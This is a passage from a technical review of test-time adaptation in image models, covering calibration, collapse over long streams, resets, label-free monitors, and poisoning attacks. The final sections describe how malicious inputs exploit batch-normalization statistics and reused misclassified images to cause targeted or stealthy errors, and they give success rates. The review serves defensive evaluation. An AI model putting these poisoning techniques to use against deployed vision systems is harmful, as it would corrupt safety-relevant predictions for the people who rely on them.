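Finally, Tent's updates may have been small, because the entropy gradient is close to zero for nearly certain predictions and many patches may have been easy to classify. On ImageNet-C, Han, Na and Hwang observed that ECE tended to rise as adapted models outperformed the unadapted one. On the tissue slides, Tent caused neither a gain nor a loss, as one would expect if its updates had little effect on the predictions.

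### Patients whose results get worse

In medical segmentation, an average can hide harm. A segmentation model labels every pixel of an image, for example as heart or background. In *Should This Case Be Adapted?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) adapted such a model to 230 cardiac MRI cases from a different scanner manufacturer, restoring the original weights after each case. They measured accuracy by the Dice score, which is twice the overlap between the predicted and true regions divided by the sum of their areas.

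EATA, which also had no average effect on the tissue slides, changed the average Dice score by 0.00006, which is indistinguishable from zero. However, 58.7% of the cases got worse, and larger gains in the others offset those losses. The study measured accuracy and not ECE, so it doesn't show that calibration varied in the same way, but this variation is a good reason to ask for results by hospital or by patient.

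The model's own certainty was almost useless for predicting harm from adaptation. For each case, the researchers measured how much of the area that adaptation had relabeled became less accurate. On the cardiac scans, this harm had a rank correlation of 0.03 with entropy and −0.01 with confidence. It correlated much more strongly, at 0.60, with the number of separate regions where the adapted and unadapted models disagreed. However, no signal they tried reliably predicted whether a case's overall Dice score would fall.

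One system adapted cases selectively, using disagreement with the unadapted model to decide which ones. It used the unadapted model for 130 of the 230 cases, and the share of cases that got worse fell from 58.7% to 20.0%. But its average Dice score was 0.849, the same as the unadapted model's. On prostate scans, two updates per case raised the score from 0.738 to 0.753. The selective system reduced the harm there too, but it reached only 0.739, losing nearly all of the benefit.

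### Calibration of object detectors

Detectors draw boxes around objects and attach a class and a confidence to each box. *Leveraging Multi-Rater Annotations to Calibrate Object Detectors in Microscopy Imaging* (2026) notes that one image can yield hundreds of detections, so researchers sort detections into confidence bins instead of images. The detection expected calibration error (D-ECE) replaces accuracy in each bin with precision, the share of boxes that match a real object:

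$$\text{D-ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{prec}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of detections in bin $b$ and $N$ is the total. Suppose the thermal camera's detector produces 40 boxes with an average confidence of 0.95, and 34 of them match a real object. Precision is 0.85, so the gap is 0.10. If the detector also produces no boxes for ten other people, D-ECE stays the same because it includes only detections. A handoff threshold can't catch these misses either, since there is no detection to pass to a human.

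Some versions of D-ECE also sort boxes by position or shape. According to *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025), detectors are generally less well calibrated at the edges of an image than in the middle. On a fence camera, people may first come into view at the edges.

In *TeST*, Sinha, Gehler and colleagues (2022) measured D-ECE after adapting a detector to four shifts in driving images. Each method adapted to 64 unlabeled images. Test-time training (TTT) adapts the detector by training it on a second task, predicting how far an image has been rotated. The paper's own method, TeST, first trains one copy of the network to produce similar features for mildly and strongly distorted versions of an image. A second copy then learns from the first copy's predictions while also minimizing entropy.

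| Shift | TTT | Tent | TeST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated to real streets | 13.2% | 15.6% | 8.9% |
| Clear weather to fog | 10.4% | 11.3% | 9.0% |
| Cityscapes to KITTI (new location) | 10.5% | 11.8% | 8.5% |
| Cityscapes to BDD100K (new location) | 9.6% | 10.2% | 8.3% |

Tent had the highest D-ECE on every shift, and its gap from the other methods was widest on the shift between simulated and real images. But the calibration comparison, unlike the accuracy comparison, leaves out the unadapted detector, so Tent may have made calibration worse or only improved it less than the others did. The result also doesn't show that entropy minimization caused Tent's higher error, because TeST uses it too.

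More recent evidence is scarce. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of detection under shift, describes test-time adaptation as barely explored for detectors. A paper can also use the word "calibration" without measuring calibration. *FACTOR* (2026), for example, "calibrates" a detector by correcting its class scores when changes such as fog make them unstable. It evaluates the result by average precision, which depends on how the detector ranks its boxes, not on whether boxes scored 0.9 are correct 90% of the time.

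### Segmentation of scans and streets

For segmentation, researchers usually compute ECE over pixels, which can make a model look better calibrated than it is. Suppose the model is perfectly calibrated on the 95% of an image that is easy background, but on the remaining 5% its confidence is 0.90 and its accuracy is 0.60. The ECE is only 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.015, even though the model is badly overconfident on the part that matters. *CARD* (2026), which studies MRI scans, avoids much of this problem by measuring calibration only on the true object and a 10-pixel margin around it.

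*Exploiting Intermediate Reconstructions in Optical Coherence Tomography for Test-Time Adaption* (2026) reports one of the few recent measurements of calibration after adaptation. On retinal scans from two makes of scanner, its method had an ECE of about 0.007 and 0.003, compared with 0.013 and 0.005 for a baseline called GARD. The lower errors are encouraging, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adaptation, and such small values may partly reflect background that is easy to classify.

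Most results for road scenes measure only accuracy, usually as mean intersection over union (mIoU), which is the overlap of the predicted and true regions divided by the total area they cover, averaged over classes. Maharana and colleagues compare methods on a model trained in clear weather and adapted to fog, night, rain and snow. The unadapted model scored 56.7%. Recomputing statistics lowered this to 55.3% and Tent lowered it to 54.2%, while CoTTA raised it to 59.3%. The researchers attribute the poor results of recomputed statistics and Tent to the model's use of layer normalization, though that explains a lack of improvement better than a decline.

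In *Towards Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation Utilizing the Wisdom of Crowds in Entropy Minimization*, Lee, Das and colleagues found that after a long adaptation, Tent labeled a motorcycle and some guardrails as road. These mistakes may have been confident, because Tent minimizes entropy even on pixels of classes the model doesn't have, such as guardrails, but the researchers didn't measure calibration error. When they used the true labels to exclude pixels of unknown classes from the updates, Tent's average mIoU rose from 37.34% to 38.94%.

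Calibration can be measured on these streets, since *DA-Cal* (2026) reports ECE and Brier scores for the same change from clear to bad weather. However, it studies domain adaptation before the model is used, not test-time adaptation.

### Infrared, radar and aerial images

No published study appears to have measured calibration after test-time adaptation on infrared, radar or aerial images, including images for military target recognition. The closest studies either adapt a model and measure only its accuracy, or measure calibration without adapting the model.

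In *Deep transductive transfer learning for automatic target recognition*, Sami, Nasrabadi and Rao (2023) adapted a vehicle classifier from mid-wave infrared to unlabeled visible-light images. The images show ten classes of vehicle at distances of 1 to 5 kilometers. They reported an accuracy of 71.56%, but accuracy does not measure how many of the errors had high confidence. Their method adapts to a whole collection of images at once rather than to a stream during use.

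*The Paired Thermal Channel Is Two Orthogonal Axes* (2026) uses ECE as its main measure for infrared detection of people, a task close to the fence camera's. But it examines the effect of adding a thermal input channel, and the detector doesn't adapt at test time.

The need for such measurements is growing. *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains* (2026) describes substantial shifts in time of day, altitude, viewpoint, sensor and weather within and between collections of infrared drone images. *Test-Time Selective Adaptation for Cross-Modal UAV Object Tracking with Token Shift* (2026) already applies test-time adaptation to drones that track objects across different types of sensor.

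Results from tissue slides are a poor substitute for tests on the operators' own data, because the pathology models were adapted on a limited stream from one hospital at a time, whereas a thermal camera's images change between day and night, and most frames may show an empty fence. The operators would have to label some of their own detections and compare the adapted and unadapted models on them. If 10% of detections above the threshold are wrong, a random sample of 200 of them would usually give an estimate between about 6% and 14%. Halving that range would take about 800 detections, and the operators would need a separate sample for each condition they wanted to check.

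## Long streams, collapse and its warning signs

A camera on a fence may run for months, far longer than most tests of adaptation. Over long streams, many methods collapse. Accuracy drops below the unadapted model's, and the adapted model often assigns most inputs to a few classes. Confidence tends to stay high or rise as this happens, so a confidence threshold for handoff doesn't catch the errors.

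### The two phases of entropy minimization

Minimizing entropy usually helps at first and does harm later. Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (*The Entropy Enigma*, 2024) traced both effects to the embeddings that a network passes to its final layer. They ran Tent on a ResNet-50 for 50,000 steps on ImageNet-C and two similar sets of corrupted images, and restricted the analysis to 16 broad classes. As Tent adapted the network, they measured how tightly the embeddings clustered and how far each cluster's center lay from the average embedding of a matching class in clean images.

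In the first phase, the embeddings gather into tighter clusters that stay close to the training classes, and accuracy rises. The improvement in clustering correlated with the gain in accuracy (0.70). In the second phase, the clusters drift away from the training classes, and accuracy falls. Tent keeps the final layer fixed, so that layer can't adjust to the drift. The increase in distance correlated with the change in accuracy (−0.79).

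Clustering improved in more than 98% of cases in both phases. Entropy also keeps falling, so neither measure shows when the first phase has ended. The length of the first phase varied with the data, so no fixed number of steps is safe for every stream.

A second experiment tested the usual reason for minimizing entropy, that confident predictions tend to be right. Press and colleagues took ImageNet-C images with moderate Gaussian noise and removed the 45% that the model initially classified correctly. They then used Tent to adapt the model to the remaining images, all of which it had misclassified. Accuracy on held-out images still rose by 10.50 points, compared with 12.38 when Tent used the full set. When they removed every image whose true class was among the model's top ten guesses, the gain was still 7.88 points.

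So Tent doesn't need correct labels to reinforce, and most of the gain must come from its changes to features that all images share.

### How collapse ruins calibration

Suppose a model sorts images into ten equally common classes, and after a long adaptation it assigns every image to one class with a confidence of 0.99. It is right 10% of the time. All its predictions fall into one confidence bin, so its ECE is 0.99 − 0.10 = 0.89. The table compares it with a calibrated model that has a confidence of 0.80 on every image. (Both spread the remaining probability evenly over the other nine classes.)

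| | Calibrated model | Collapsed model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 10% |
| Confidence | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| ECE | 0.00 | 0.89 |
| Brier score | 0.36 | 1.78 |
| Average entropy | 0.94 | 0.08 |

Collapse greatly lowers entropy, the only quantity in the table that Tent minimizes, but makes the model much worse in every other respect. Han, Na and Hwang point out that predicting a single class for all images is a trivial way to minimize entropy. The gradient also vanishes once predictions are nearly certain, so further updates are unlikely to reverse the collapse.

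If the fence camera's model collapsed, it might label every warm shape "animal" at 0.99. All detections would clear the 0.9 threshold, so none would go to the human. A higher threshold wouldn't help, since it would pass either everything or nothing. Temperature scaling could lower the confidence to match the accuracy, but it couldn't separate right predictions from wrong ones.

Real collapses come close to this. In *AETTA*, Lee, Chottananurak and colleagues (2024) ran six methods through the 15 corruptions of CIFAR-100-C without resetting them, and compared average confidence with accuracy on each batch. A batch's ECE can't be smaller than the gap between the two. As Tent's accuracy fell, its confidence rose and its predictions gathered in a few classes. The gap averaged 58 points for Tent and 77 for EATA, even after temperature scaling. When they restarted from the original model for each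 corruption, the gaps were 17 and 28 points, so most of the gap came from carrying updates over from one corruption to the next. SAR, which didn't collapse, had a gap of about 24 points either way.

Collapse can also be sudden. When Han, Na and Hwang tested a Vision Transformer on ImageNet-C, the error with pseudo-labeling rose from 45.7% on frost, the ninth corruption, to 93.8% on fog, the tenth. It reached 98.5% on the next corruption, a change in brightness, where the unadapted model's error was 26.4%.

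### Periodic resets

Short benchmarks miss many collapses. *RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) introduced a much longer one called Continually Changing Corruptions (CCC). It applies two ImageNet-C corruptions to each image and gradually strengthens one while weakening the other. Each run has 7.5 million images, ten times as many as the full ImageNet-C sequence of 15 corruptions. CCC sets the severities to keep the unadapted network's accuracy nearly constant, so a fall in accuracy reflects the adaptation rather than harder images.

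These are the average accuracies for a ResNet-50 on both benchmarks. ETA is EATA without the penalty that keeps weights near their original values.

| Method | 15 corruptions in turn | CCC, medium difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Recomputed statistics | 31.5% | 27.9% |
| Tent | 15.6% | 1.4% |
| CoTTA | 34.0% | 7.7% |
| ETA | 43.8% | 1.1% |
| EATA | 41.8% | 35.4% |
| RDumb | 46.5% | 38.9% |

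ETA was better than EATA on the shorter benchmark but almost useless on the longer one, so anyone relying on the shorter benchmark would have chosen the wrong method. Simply recomputing the statistics for each batch, which carries nothing over to the next, beat the unadapted model on both benchmarks.

RDumb uses ETA's loss and returns the model to its original weights every 1,000 steps (64,000 images). It had the best average accuracy on both benchmarks, even though several competitors had elaborate protections against collapse. EATA was the only earlier weight-updating method that stayed more accurate than the unadapted ResNet-50 throughout CCC. With a Vision Transformer, even EATA did worse than the unadapted model at medium difficulty, with 38.5% accuracy compared with 42.0%, while RDumb reached 50.2%.

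A reset should also limit the growth of overconfidence, since it restores the original calibration along with the original weights. But confidence could climb between resets and drop at each one. The same warm shape might exceed the camera's confidence threshold just before a reset and be sent to a human just after it. Press and colleagues measured only accuracy, so the size of this effect isn't known.

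The main weakness of resetting is that someone has to choose the interval. A long interval may let the model collapse before the reset, while a short one discards useful adaptation. Press and colleagues chose theirs using four types of corruption held out from the main benchmark, which is more information than most operators have about their own stream.

### Methods meant to prevent collapse

SAR, CoTTA, PeTTA and ranked entropy minimization each restrict the updates in a different way.

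SAR skips images that produce large gradients, because these can push the model toward collapse, and steers the model toward flat regions of the loss, where a bad update does less damage. It also treats very low entropy as a sign of failure, and resets the model when the running average of the entropy falls below a set threshold. But the threshold is hard to transfer. When Lee and colleagues applied the reset rule to other methods, it raised Tent's average accuracy by 24 points but never helped EATA, which had also collapsed.

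CoTTA keeps two copies of the network. The student learns to match the teacher's predictions on altered copies of the images, and the teacher's weights are a moving average of the student's:

$$\theta^{\text{teacher}}_n = \beta\,\theta^{\text{teacher}}_{n-1} + (1-\beta)\,\theta^{\text{student}}_n$$

With the usual $\beta$ of 0.999, the teacher changes slowly, so a single bad update hardly affects it. CoTTA also returns a random 0.1% of the weights to their original values at every step, but these two safeguards did not prevent collapse on CCC.

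*Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, from September 2026, explains why a weight-averaged teacher only delays the problem. After $n$ steps, the original weights' share in the teacher is $\beta^n$. With $\beta = 0.999$, that is 37% after 1,000 steps and under 1% after 5,000. By then the teacher is almost entirely an average of past students, and it passes their mistakes on to the next one.

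The proposed remedy is to never update the teacher. The researchers tried this on four teacher-student methods, using CCC and four other test sets that they repeated 20 times. Accuracy ended at least one point below the unadapted model's in 21 of 40 tests with a moving-average teacher, and in three with a fixed teacher. The student could still improve, and it usually became more accurate than its teacher. But a fixed teacher can also reduce the accuracy of a student that does well with a moving-average teacher. CoTTA's accuracy on repeated ImageNet-C was 52.8% with the moving average and 35.4% with the fixed teacher.

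PeTTA, from Hoang, Vo and Do (2023), in *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios*, varies the restriction instead. For each class, it compares the average embedding of recent images with the average from the original model, and turns the squared distance $d^2$ between them (scaled by the original variance) into a number between 0 and 1:

$$\gamma = 1 - e^{-d^2}, \qquad \lambda = \gamma\lambda_0, \qquad \alpha = (1-\gamma)\,\alpha_0$$

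Here $\lambda$ is the strength of the pull toward the original weights and $\alpha$ is the speed at which the teacher follows the student. The teacher moves at 90% of full speed when $d^2$ is 0.1 and at 14% when $d^2$ is 2. PeTTA thus slows down as the clusters drift, and Press and colleagues linked this drift to falling accuracy. PeTTA needs some images from the original conditions to calculate the starting averages.

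PeTTA also has a term that keeps its predictions close to the unadapted model's. This term alone reduced the average error on a long ImageNet-C stream from 93.4% to 68.1%, and the complete method reduced it to 60.5%. The term presumably restrains confidence too, though the study didn't measure calibration.

Hoang and colleagues reported that PeTTA reached an accuracy of about 36% on CCC, roughly double the unadapted model's 17%. In the later September 2026 study, PeTTA reached 13.4%, below the unadapted model's 16.8%. The unadapted model's accuracy was nearly the same in both studies, so a difference in image difficulty probably doesn't explain PeTTA's lower result, but the setups may have differed in other ways.

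The simple method has held up better. Averaged over the five long streams in the 2026 study, with batches of 64, RDumb had the highest accuracy of all:

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unadapted | 36.4% |
| Tent | 17.4% |
| CoTTA | 42.7% |
| Recomputed statistics | 46.4% |
| PeTTA | 46.6% |
| SAR | 49.6% |
| AdaContrast with a fixed teacher | 50.4% |
| EATA | 50.5% |
| RDumb | 53.3% |

With batches of 10, AdaContrast with a fixed teacher was ahead, at 48.8% against RDumb's 46.2%.

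Han, Na and Hwang's ranked entropy minimization changes the objective. It hides growing portions of each image, starting with the parts a Vision Transformer attends to most. A prediction should be less certain when more of the object is hidden. One term trains the model to make its predictions on heavily masked images resemble those on lightly masked ones. Another penalizes the model unless its entropy is lower on the lightly masked image by a set margin. A model that ignores its input can't satisfy this second term, because its entropy is the same for both images. Entropy still falls during adaptation, but more gradually.

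Over one pass through ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions, the average error was 39.2%, compared with 45.2% for SAR, 51.0% for Tent and 54.8% for CoTTA. On CIFAR-10-C it was 9.4%, while the other three all had errors of at least 23%. These are large gains, but a stream of 15 corruptions is too short to rule out a slower collapse, since ETA also looked stable over that length.

### Streams in a harmful order

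Real conditions recur, and Hoang and colleagues give the example of a surveillance camera that goes through the same changes of light every day. They imitated this by running methods through the same 15 corruptions 20 times, with a few classes dominating each batch. The table gives error rates on the first and last passes. RoTTA keeps a small, class-balanced memory of recent images and learns from that instead of the raw batch. PeTTA uses the same kind of memory.

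| Method | CIFAR-10-C, pass 1 | CIFAR-10-C, pass 20 | ImageNet-C, pass 1 | ImageNet-C, pass 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 43.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 82.0% |
| CoTTA | 82.2% | 89.3% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| EATA | 81.6% | 89.4% | 60.4% | 99.0% |
| RoTTA | 24.6% | 70.3% | 68.3% | 99.6% |
| RDumb | 31.1% | 32.4% | 72.2% | 73.1% |
| PeTTA | 24.3% | 23.0% | 65.3% | 60.2% |

RoTTA and PeTTA performed almost equally on the first pass through CIFAR-10-C, but RoTTA was worse than the unadapted model from the seventh pass on. CoTTA and EATA failed immediately on CIFAR-10-C, where a batch dominated by a few classes gives misleading normalization statistics.

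A simulation shows how small errors can build up to collapse. Hoang and colleagues drew numbers from two overlapping bell curves centered on 0 and 2, and had a simple classifier keep re-estimating both curves from its own labels. The estimates were stable until the researchers began switching 10% of the correct labels for the second curve at each step. The first curve then moved toward the second, which caused more errors and moved it further. It ended up centered on 1 and covering all the data, and the classifier gave every number the same label.

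Image classifiers collapse in much the same way, with similar classes merging first. After 20 passes, RoTTA labeled almost every animal "deer" and the vehicles "airplane". This suggests that the fence camera's model is more likely to merge "person" with "animal" than with "vehicle", which is the worse of the two errors for a security system.

Someone can also choose the order to cause harm. Hoang, Vo and Do (2024), in *R.I.P*, describe an attack that reuses incorrect predictions. The attacker picks a class, submits labeled images of it, keeps those that the model gets wrong and submits them again in later batches. This requires no access to the model's weights and no changes to any image. The researchers repeated it for 500 rounds, using images with impulse noise, and averaged the error over all classes:

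| Method | CIFAR-10-C, normal | CIFAR-10-C, attacked | CIFAR-100-C, normal | CIFAR-100-C, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 72.9% | 72.9% | 39.4% | 39.4% |
| CoTTA | 31.1% | 34.2% | 42.6% | 43.8% |
| EATA | 29.5% | 34.9% | 29.3% | 42.5% |
| PeTTA | 33.9% | 47.0% | 36.3% | 46.2% |
| RoTTA | 44.9% | 58.7% | 37.5% | 53.5% |

All seven adaptation methods in the study did worse under attack, and on CIFAR-100-C they all had a higher error than the unadapted model. The effect was smaller on ImageNet-C, where PeTTA's error rose from 74.4% to 81.7% and the errors of CoTTA and EATA hardly changed.

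The researchers attribute the attack's success to the altered copies of images that many methods train on. Copies of a misclassified image surround the original, so training on them spreads the wrong label to nearby inputs that belong to the right class. In their ablation, stronger alterations made the attack more effective, and plain entropy minimization without altered copies resisted it well. This can't be the whole explanation, because EATA doesn't use altered copies and its error on CIFAR-100-C still rose by 13 points.

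The attack is limited in practice because the attacker needs labels to find the mistakes and has to occupy the stream for a long time. But the same thing could happen by accident. If a warm ventilation duct stands in the camera's view and the model labels it "person", the stream repeats that mistake in every frame.

A fixed model has none of these problems. *Test-Time Adaptation via Dual Distillation for Videos Under Severe Distribution Shifts* (2026) tested CLIP with frozen weights on the same videos in random order, class by class, in two half-passes over the classes, and in batches of a single class. Its accuracy was identical each time. Replaying a recorded stream in several orders is therefore an easy way to test an adapting system, because any difference in accuracy comes from the adaptation.

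### Label flips and dropout

Several methods are designed to estimate accuracy without labels. Comparing such an estimate with the model's average confidence would show whether the model is overconfident overall, but not whether its detections above the handoff threshold are reliable.

Weighted Flips, which Press and colleagues introduced in *The Entropy Enigma*, counts how many predictions change during adaptation. If the starting model already separates the classes well, minimizing entropy should change few labels. If it separates them badly, many labels should flip. The method records predictions for 1,000 images, adapts for 1,000 steps with RDumb and then adds up the flips. Each flip counts by the image's initial confidence rank, from 0 for the least certain image to 1 for the most certain. A fitted curve converts the total $x$ into an accuracy in percent:

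$$f(x) = 0.00036x^2 - 0.32x + 75.66$$

The estimate is about 76% with no flips. With 300 flips at an average rank of 0.4, $x$ is 120 and the estimate falls to 42%. The average error over 23 datasets was 5.75 points, about 30% lower than the next best method's. The same curve worked for several other network designs.

The method assumes that flips relate to accuracy on new data as they did on the labeled images used for the fit, which were clean ImageNet images and a few held-out corruptions. The number of flips mainly measures how hard the data is for the starting model. It doesn't show whether adaptation has helped, because a flip can correct a mistake as well as create one. If a model collapsed and all 1,000 labels flipped, the formula would estimate accuracy at about 6%, which would at least raise suspicion. Press and colleagues didn't test this, because they always stopped at RDumb's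 reset, before a collapse was likely.

AETTA, a method by Lee and colleagues, estimates the model's current accuracy. It classifies each batch once normally and ten times with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network's internal output. It then estimates the error rate as the share of dropout predictions that disagree with the normal ones. In theory, this share equals the error rate if the dropout versions behave like independently trained models and their combined predictions are calibrated.

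A collapsed model violates the second condition badly. It gives the same answer with or without dropout, so disagreement is close to zero and the model appears nearly perfect. AETTA therefore multiplies the disagreement by a correction for skewed predictions:

$$\text{estimated error} = \left(\frac{E_{\text{avg}}}{E_{\text{max}}}\right)^{-3} \times \text{disagreement}$$

$E_{\text{avg}}$ is the entropy of the batch's average prediction, and $E_{\text{max}}$ is its maximum possible value. If the predictions cover all classes evenly, the correction is 1. If they evenly cover only five of ten classes, it is about 2.9, and a disagreement of 20% becomes an estimated error of 59%. For the collapsed model with a confidence of 0.99, the correction is roughly 26,000, so even one disagreement in 10,000 predictions would indicate total failure. With no disagreement, the estimated error would still be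 zero.

AETTA kept working after collapse. On the long CIFAR-100-C stream, its estimates were off by 5.9 points on average for Tent and 4.2 for EATA. They were worse for some methods that hadn't collapsed, and the largest average error on the long streams was 19.2 points, on ImageNet-C. The correction assumes that a healthy batch contains a balanced mix of classes. If a fence camera faced a crowd, a model would correctly label almost everything "person", and AETTA could wrongly treat that as collapse.

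Lee and colleagues also used the estimates to decide when to reset. Their system restored the original weights if the last five estimates were lower than the five before, or if one fell below a floor such as 20%. This raised average accuracy by 49 points for EATA and 37 for Tent, but reduced it by 5 to 6 points for SAR, RoTTA and SoTTA, which didn't need resetting. The average gain over six methods was 11.7 points, compared with 8.7 for a system that was given the exact times the corruption changed and reset then.

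### Agreement between adapted models

Two independently trained classifiers that often disagree can't both be accurate, though classifiers that agree may be making the same mistakes. Lee and colleagues tried the way of estimating accuracy from disagreement that takes the least computation, which is to compare the model's predictions just before and after its latest update. On the long CIFAR-100-C stream, the accuracy estimates were off by 81 points for Tent and 94 for EATA. One update changes few predictions, so a collapsed model agrees with its previous version on nearly everything.

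Agreement between separately trained networks is more informative. *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line* (Kim, Sun and colleagues, 2023) builds on an earlier finding that if one plots each network's accuracy on familiar data against its accuracy on shifted data, the points often lie close to a straight line (after a standard rescaling of the percentages). The agreement rates between pairs of networks, plotted the same way, often lie close to the same line. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so one can fit the line to the agreement rates and use it to predict a network's accuracy on shifted data from its accuracy on familiar data.

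Without adaptation, this failed on several shifts, including CIFAR-10 images with Gaussian noise. There, the line explained only 18% of the variation in agreement, and the accuracy estimates were off by 11.99 points. After each network had adapted with Tent, the points lay almost exactly on a line and the error fell to 2.34 points. Kim and colleagues found a likely reason in the embeddings. Adaptation raised the cosine similarity between the class averages for noisy and clean images from 0.69 to 0.99, so they pointed in nearly the same direction. The remaining shift was mostly a change of scale, and theory predicts a straight line for that kind of shift.

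The method needs a collection of networks, all adapting in the same way, and labeled data from the original conditions. It remained accurate on shifts where adaptation had reduced the networks' accuracy, so it can reveal moderate harm. It probably can't measure a collapse, because two collapsed networks agree on everything or nothing, depending on whether they collapsed onto the same class, though all of them may be equally inaccurate. Kim and colleagues largely avoided the problem by using SAR for the vision transformers, on which the other adaptation methods tend to collapse.

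### Sequential monitoring

An operator may care less about the exact accuracy than about whether it has fallen below an acceptable level. The usual statistical tests are unsuitable for checking this after every batch, because repeated checks eventually produce a false alarm. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) uses bounds that stay valid however often one checks them, but it requires labels from the stream. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to models that adapt at test time and removes the need for those labels.

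The monitor keeps 1,000 labeled images from the original conditions. It uses them to set a confidence threshold below which predictions are likely to be wrong, then flags images in the stream that fall below it. To get a lower bound on the error rate, it takes the share of the stream it flagged and subtracts the share of the labeled images it flagged even though the model was right. If these shares are 40% and 8%, at least 32% of predictions on the stream should be wrong. It raises an alarm when this bound, after an allowance for chance, exceeds the original error rate by more than a chosen tolerance.

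The bound can hold even when calibration is poor, as long as confidence roughly separates right predictions from wrong ones and false flags in the stream don't exceed those on the labeled images by more than the number of errors the monitor misses. Only labels from the stream can confirm this, though it held in nearly all of the tests.

Because Tent keeps raising confidence, a fixed cutoff would soon flag too few images. The monitor therefore recalculates the cutoff on the labeled images after each update. On severely corrupted ImageNet images, the alarm went off in under 25 steps with every adaptation method. It did not go off on ordinary ImageNet images, or on satellite images where the error rose steadily but remained within the tolerance.

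Schirmer and colleagues then forced a collapse by running Tent with a very high learning rate until it assigned every image to one class. The alarm went off soon afterward, which is surprising because the monitor relies on the model's own confidence. This is probably because the collapsed model also gets nearly all of the labeled images wrong, so the best cutoff flags almost everything.

Lee and colleagues' results support that explanation. One of their baselines estimated accuracy by testing the adapted model on labeled images from the original conditions. On the long CIFAR-100-C stream, the estimate was within 11 points of the true accuracy for Tent and 2 points for EATA, both of which had collapsed. For methods that hadn't collapsed, it was far too high, by up to 46 points, because the original images were easier than the corrupted ones. Regularly testing a model on a few hundred labeled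 images from the original conditions is therefore a good way to detect a collapse, though a poor way to estimate accuracy in fog.

The monitor can track the Brier score instead of the error rate, which makes it sensitive to calibration as well as accuracy. It is less suitable for T3A and similar methods that change only the last layer, because their confidence varied so little between images that the alarm failed under severe shift. Using the distance to the nearest class template instead of confidence worked better for these methods.

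The monitor's guarantee against false alarms assumes that images arrive independently, which consecutive frames from a camera don't. The monitor also tracks the average error since the start of the stream, so a long period of low error delays the alarm. Suppose the error rate is 10% for 1,000 batches, then jumps to 90%, and the alarm threshold is 15%. The average passes the threshold only after another 67 batches, even if the monitor has every label. If the jump comes after 10,000 batches, this takes 667.

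## Inputs supplied by an opponent

A fixed model handles each image separately, so an opponent who wants it to mislabel an image has to alter that image. An adapting model learns from its inputs, so one image can change its prediction for another. In test-time poisoning, an opponent uses this to cause errors on unaltered images. Studies since 2023 have produced large increases in error this way, though the largest required an opponent who knew more than most would. The researchers counted wrong labels and mostly ignored confidence, so the effect of poisoning on calibration largely has to be inferred.

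### How one image changes the prediction for another

An opponent's most direct route is through recomputed batch-normalization statistics. Suppose the thermal camera's network processes 20 images together, and one channel has a value of 1 for nineteen of them and 41 for the last. The last image raises the mean from 1 to (19 × 1 + 41)/20 = 3. Subtracting this mean turns the nineteen ordinary values into −2 instead of 0, even though those images have not changed. The variance rises to 76, so the layer also divides by about 8.7. Ordinary values that differed by 1 then differ by only 0.11, and later layers respond to them almost identically.

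If $m$ of the $n$ values in a batch lie $L$ above the mean of the others, they raise the batch mean by

$$\frac{m}{n}L$$

which is 40/20 = 2 in the example. Park, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *MedBN*, use this to prove that a single value can move a mean without limit. (In a real network, the range of valid pixel values limits $L$.)

If the method only recomputes statistics for each batch, this influence ends with the batch. Weight updates persist, so with Tent a malicious batch also changes the scales and offsets that the model applies to every later batch. Methods that keep a running average of the statistics or a memory of past images also carry the influence forward. With any of these methods, an opponent can affect an image without placing other images in the same batch.

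Park and colleagues compared an attack on a single batch, after normal adaptation up to that point, with an attack on every batch. In both cases, 40 of the 200 CIFAR-10-C images in an attacked batch were malicious. Tent's error on the other images was 28.1% when the attack hit one batch and 35.7% when it hit all of them. The error with plain recomputation, which carries nothing over between batches, also rose, from 31.0% to 35.3%. Harm accumulating in the weights can't explain that 4.3-point rise, so some other difference between the tests must, and it may also explain a similar share of Tent's 7.6-point rise. Most of the damage in this experiment seems to have happened within the batch.

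Methods that adapt to one image and then restore the original model avoid both kinds of influence, because no other image affects the prediction.

### The Distribution Invading Attack

Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, introduced the Distribution Invading Attack, which adds a few malicious images to a batch to change the predictions for the rest. A US Army AI institute partly funded the work. The attack can have any of three aims:

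- giving one chosen image a chosen wrong label (a targeted attack)
- raising the error rate on all the other images (an indiscriminate attack)
- mislabeling the chosen image while keeping the model accurate on everything else, so that nobody notices

The researchers tested six adaptation methods: recomputed statistics, Tent and four kinds of pseudo-labeling. They used batches of 200 and corruptions of medium severity. The table lists the methods from least to most vulnerable, with the share of targeted attacks that succeeded against each.

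| Benchmark | Malicious images per batch | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | 5 (2.5%) | 57.9% to 80.8% |
| ImageNet-C | 10 (5%) | 92.8% to 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 10 (5%) | 26.1% to 46.8% |
| CIFAR-10-C | 10 (5%) | 23.2% to 25.9% |
| CIFAR-10-C | 40 (20%) | 82.9% to 92.8% |

When 5% of the images were malicious, the attack worked almost always on ImageNet-C but only about a quarter of the time on CIFAR-10-C. Recomputing only the batch statistics was the most vulnerable method in every row of the results, because the main version of the attack exploited only those statistics. Methods that also updated weights were usually only a little safer.

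Indiscriminate attacks also did considerable harm. When 20 of the 200 ImageNet-C images were malicious, Tent's error on the others rose from 45.5% to 75.0%. The stealthy version succeeded more than 75% of the time on CIFAR-10-C with 40 malicious images. It lowered accuracy on the other images by only about 2 points, so an operator who watched only overall accuracy would probably miss it.

The main tests put no limit on how the malicious images could look, so a person checking them might have become suspicious. The attack still succeeded nearly every time on ImageNet-C with 32 malicious images that were almost indistinguishable from ordinary ones. With 20 images disguised as ordinary snow or fog pictures, it succeeded in 64% to 84% of trials.

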